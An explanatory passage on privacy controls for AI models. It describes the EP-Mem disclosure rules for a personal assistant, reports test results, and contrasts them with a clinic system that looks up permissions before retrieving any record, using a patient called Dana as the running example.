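EP-Mem extends the memory of an assistant that talks to other people on its user's behalf. The user sorts information into categories and her contacts into levels of closeness, which can have separate branches for private life and work. Each category normally belongs to one level, which has a *default audience*, the people who may hear such facts unless something else applies. The assistant shares a fact that fits no category only with the user.

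An individual fact can also have an allow list and a deny list. The rule for telling a person a fact is:

1. If the deny list names the person, refuse.
2. Otherwise, disclose if the allow list names the person or the person belongs to the default audience.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

Suppose Dana has an assistant like this, separate from the clinic's. She files her knee operation under health, whose default audience is her husband, mother and sister. For this fact, she puts her mother on the deny list, because her mother would worry, and her manager on the allow list, because he has to arrange cover. If her husband asks about the operation, the assistant tells him because he is in the default audience. It also tells her manager, because he is on the allow list. It refuses to tell her mother, because the deny list overrides the default audience, or a friend from work, who is on neither list and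 outside the default audience.

A default audience that depends on closeness is consistent with premise 2, that a relationship does not by itself entitle anyone to information. Dana decided who counts as close and what close people may hear, so the permission comes from her.

The rule also applies when the person asking already knows the information. If a cousin has told Dana's mother about the operation, the assistant must still refuse to discuss it with her. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality works the same way.

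Questions that combine several facts are harder. EP-Mem gives the combination the strictest level among those facts, and if they come from different branches, the default audience shrinks to the user alone. Suppose Dana's manager asks whether her operation will delay a project. He may hear about the operation because he is on its allow list, and about the project because he is in the default audience for work. But the default audience for the combined question is Dana alone, and since he is on no allow list for the project, the assistant must refuse. Refusing is too strict here, although in other cases it would stop someone from piecing together a secret.

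Sun and colleagues tested EP-Mem on 50 questions about who may hear what. Without EP-Mem, a model that had the complete scripts of the user's conversations got 22% exactly right. With EP-Mem, it used a smaller set of relevant facts and got 68%. In a test of full answers written for particular listeners, the share that contained something the listener shouldn't hear fell from about 74% to 18%. Two stronger models gained little from the basic version of EP-Mem. On 25 of the questions, one went from 64% to 68% and the other stayed at 64%, though both improved after the researchers used the system's mistakes to refine its instructions.

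The remaining errors show where this design still depends on a language model. The rule is exact, but a model assigns each fact to a category and fills in some of the exceptions. For instance, it can infer that someone who took part in an event may hear about it. If the model files Dana's antidepressant under household shopping, the rule will give the wrong people access. EP-Mem also retrieves all the relevant memories before it removes the forbidden ones, so its safety depends on the removal step.

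The user's policy also covers what other people have told her. If Dana's sister has told her in confidence about having a miscarriage, Dana's settings determine who can hear about it, even though the information is about her sister. A clinic avoids this problem when each patient's permissions control access to that patient's own record.

### Looking up permission first

For Dana's four requests, a clinic can use a simpler and stricter design. Suppose it keeps a register of permissions separate from its medical records. Each entry names a patient and a requester, the ground for the permission, the information and purposes it covers, the dates on which it starts and ends, and the member of staff who checked the evidence. When someone asks about a patient, the system takes these steps:

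1. It establishes who the requester is, through a login or another channel that staff have set up.
2. It looks for a current entry for this requester and this patient.
3. It compares the request with the scope of the entry.
4. It retrieves only the information that the entry covers and the question needs, and passes it to the model.
5. It checks the model's draft against the same scope, sends the reply and records what it disclosed.

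If any of the first three steps fails, the system retrieves nothing. The model can still give general advice or pass the conversation to staff.

The stranger has Dana's birth date, addresses and diagnoses, but he fails at the first step because he has no login. The model therefore has no patient record and no information about whether the clinic has a patient called Dana. However long he continues the conversation, the model will have nothing more to reveal than it had at the start.

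Dana's husband logs in with his own account and asks for her full record. His only entry comes from the nurse who discharged Dana and covers the medicines for her recovery, so the request fails at the third step. The assistant can explain what his permission covers and how Dana could extend it. It doesn't have to judge their marriage or how much he seems to care.

When he asks which medicine Dana takes tonight, the request passes, and the system retrieves only tonight's painkiller and its dose, not everything she has ever taken. This works only if the nurse words the entry carefully. If the entry just covers "medicines", the system might also send him a prescription that Dana has kept from him for years.

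The colleague fails the first step until staff have checked her power of attorney and given her a login. If her entry covers the full record, her request then passes every step, even if she doesn't know Dana's birthday. The system should check for the entry each time she asks, so that her access ends when Dana revokes the power of attorney.

### Where a person must decide

Staff have to create the entries, because someone must judge whether the colleague's document looks genuine and ask Dana in private what her husband may know. If a power of attorney takes effect only when a patient can no longer decide for herself, a clinician may have to examine her before the entry becomes active. A model could draft an entry from a scanned document, but staff should approve it, since a mistake in the entry affects every later answer.

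A person must also handle requests that the register doesn't cover. Suppose the nurse forgot to make an entry, Dana is too drowsy to talk, and her husband needs to know whether she has already had her evening dose. The system will retrieve nothing, however convincing he is, so a nurse has to handle his request.

Suspected abuse also requires human judgment. The assistant can hold back a large release of information and alert staff, but the clinic must decide whether to stop treating the colleague as Dana's representative.

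The lookup can't detect a borrowed password. If Dana's husband logs in as Dana, the first step identifies him as the patient, and the system gives him everything. A model might detect that the messages refer to Dana in the third person, and staff could then phone her to ask who is using the account. The clinic can also make it quick and easy for him to get his own login, so he has less reason to use hers.
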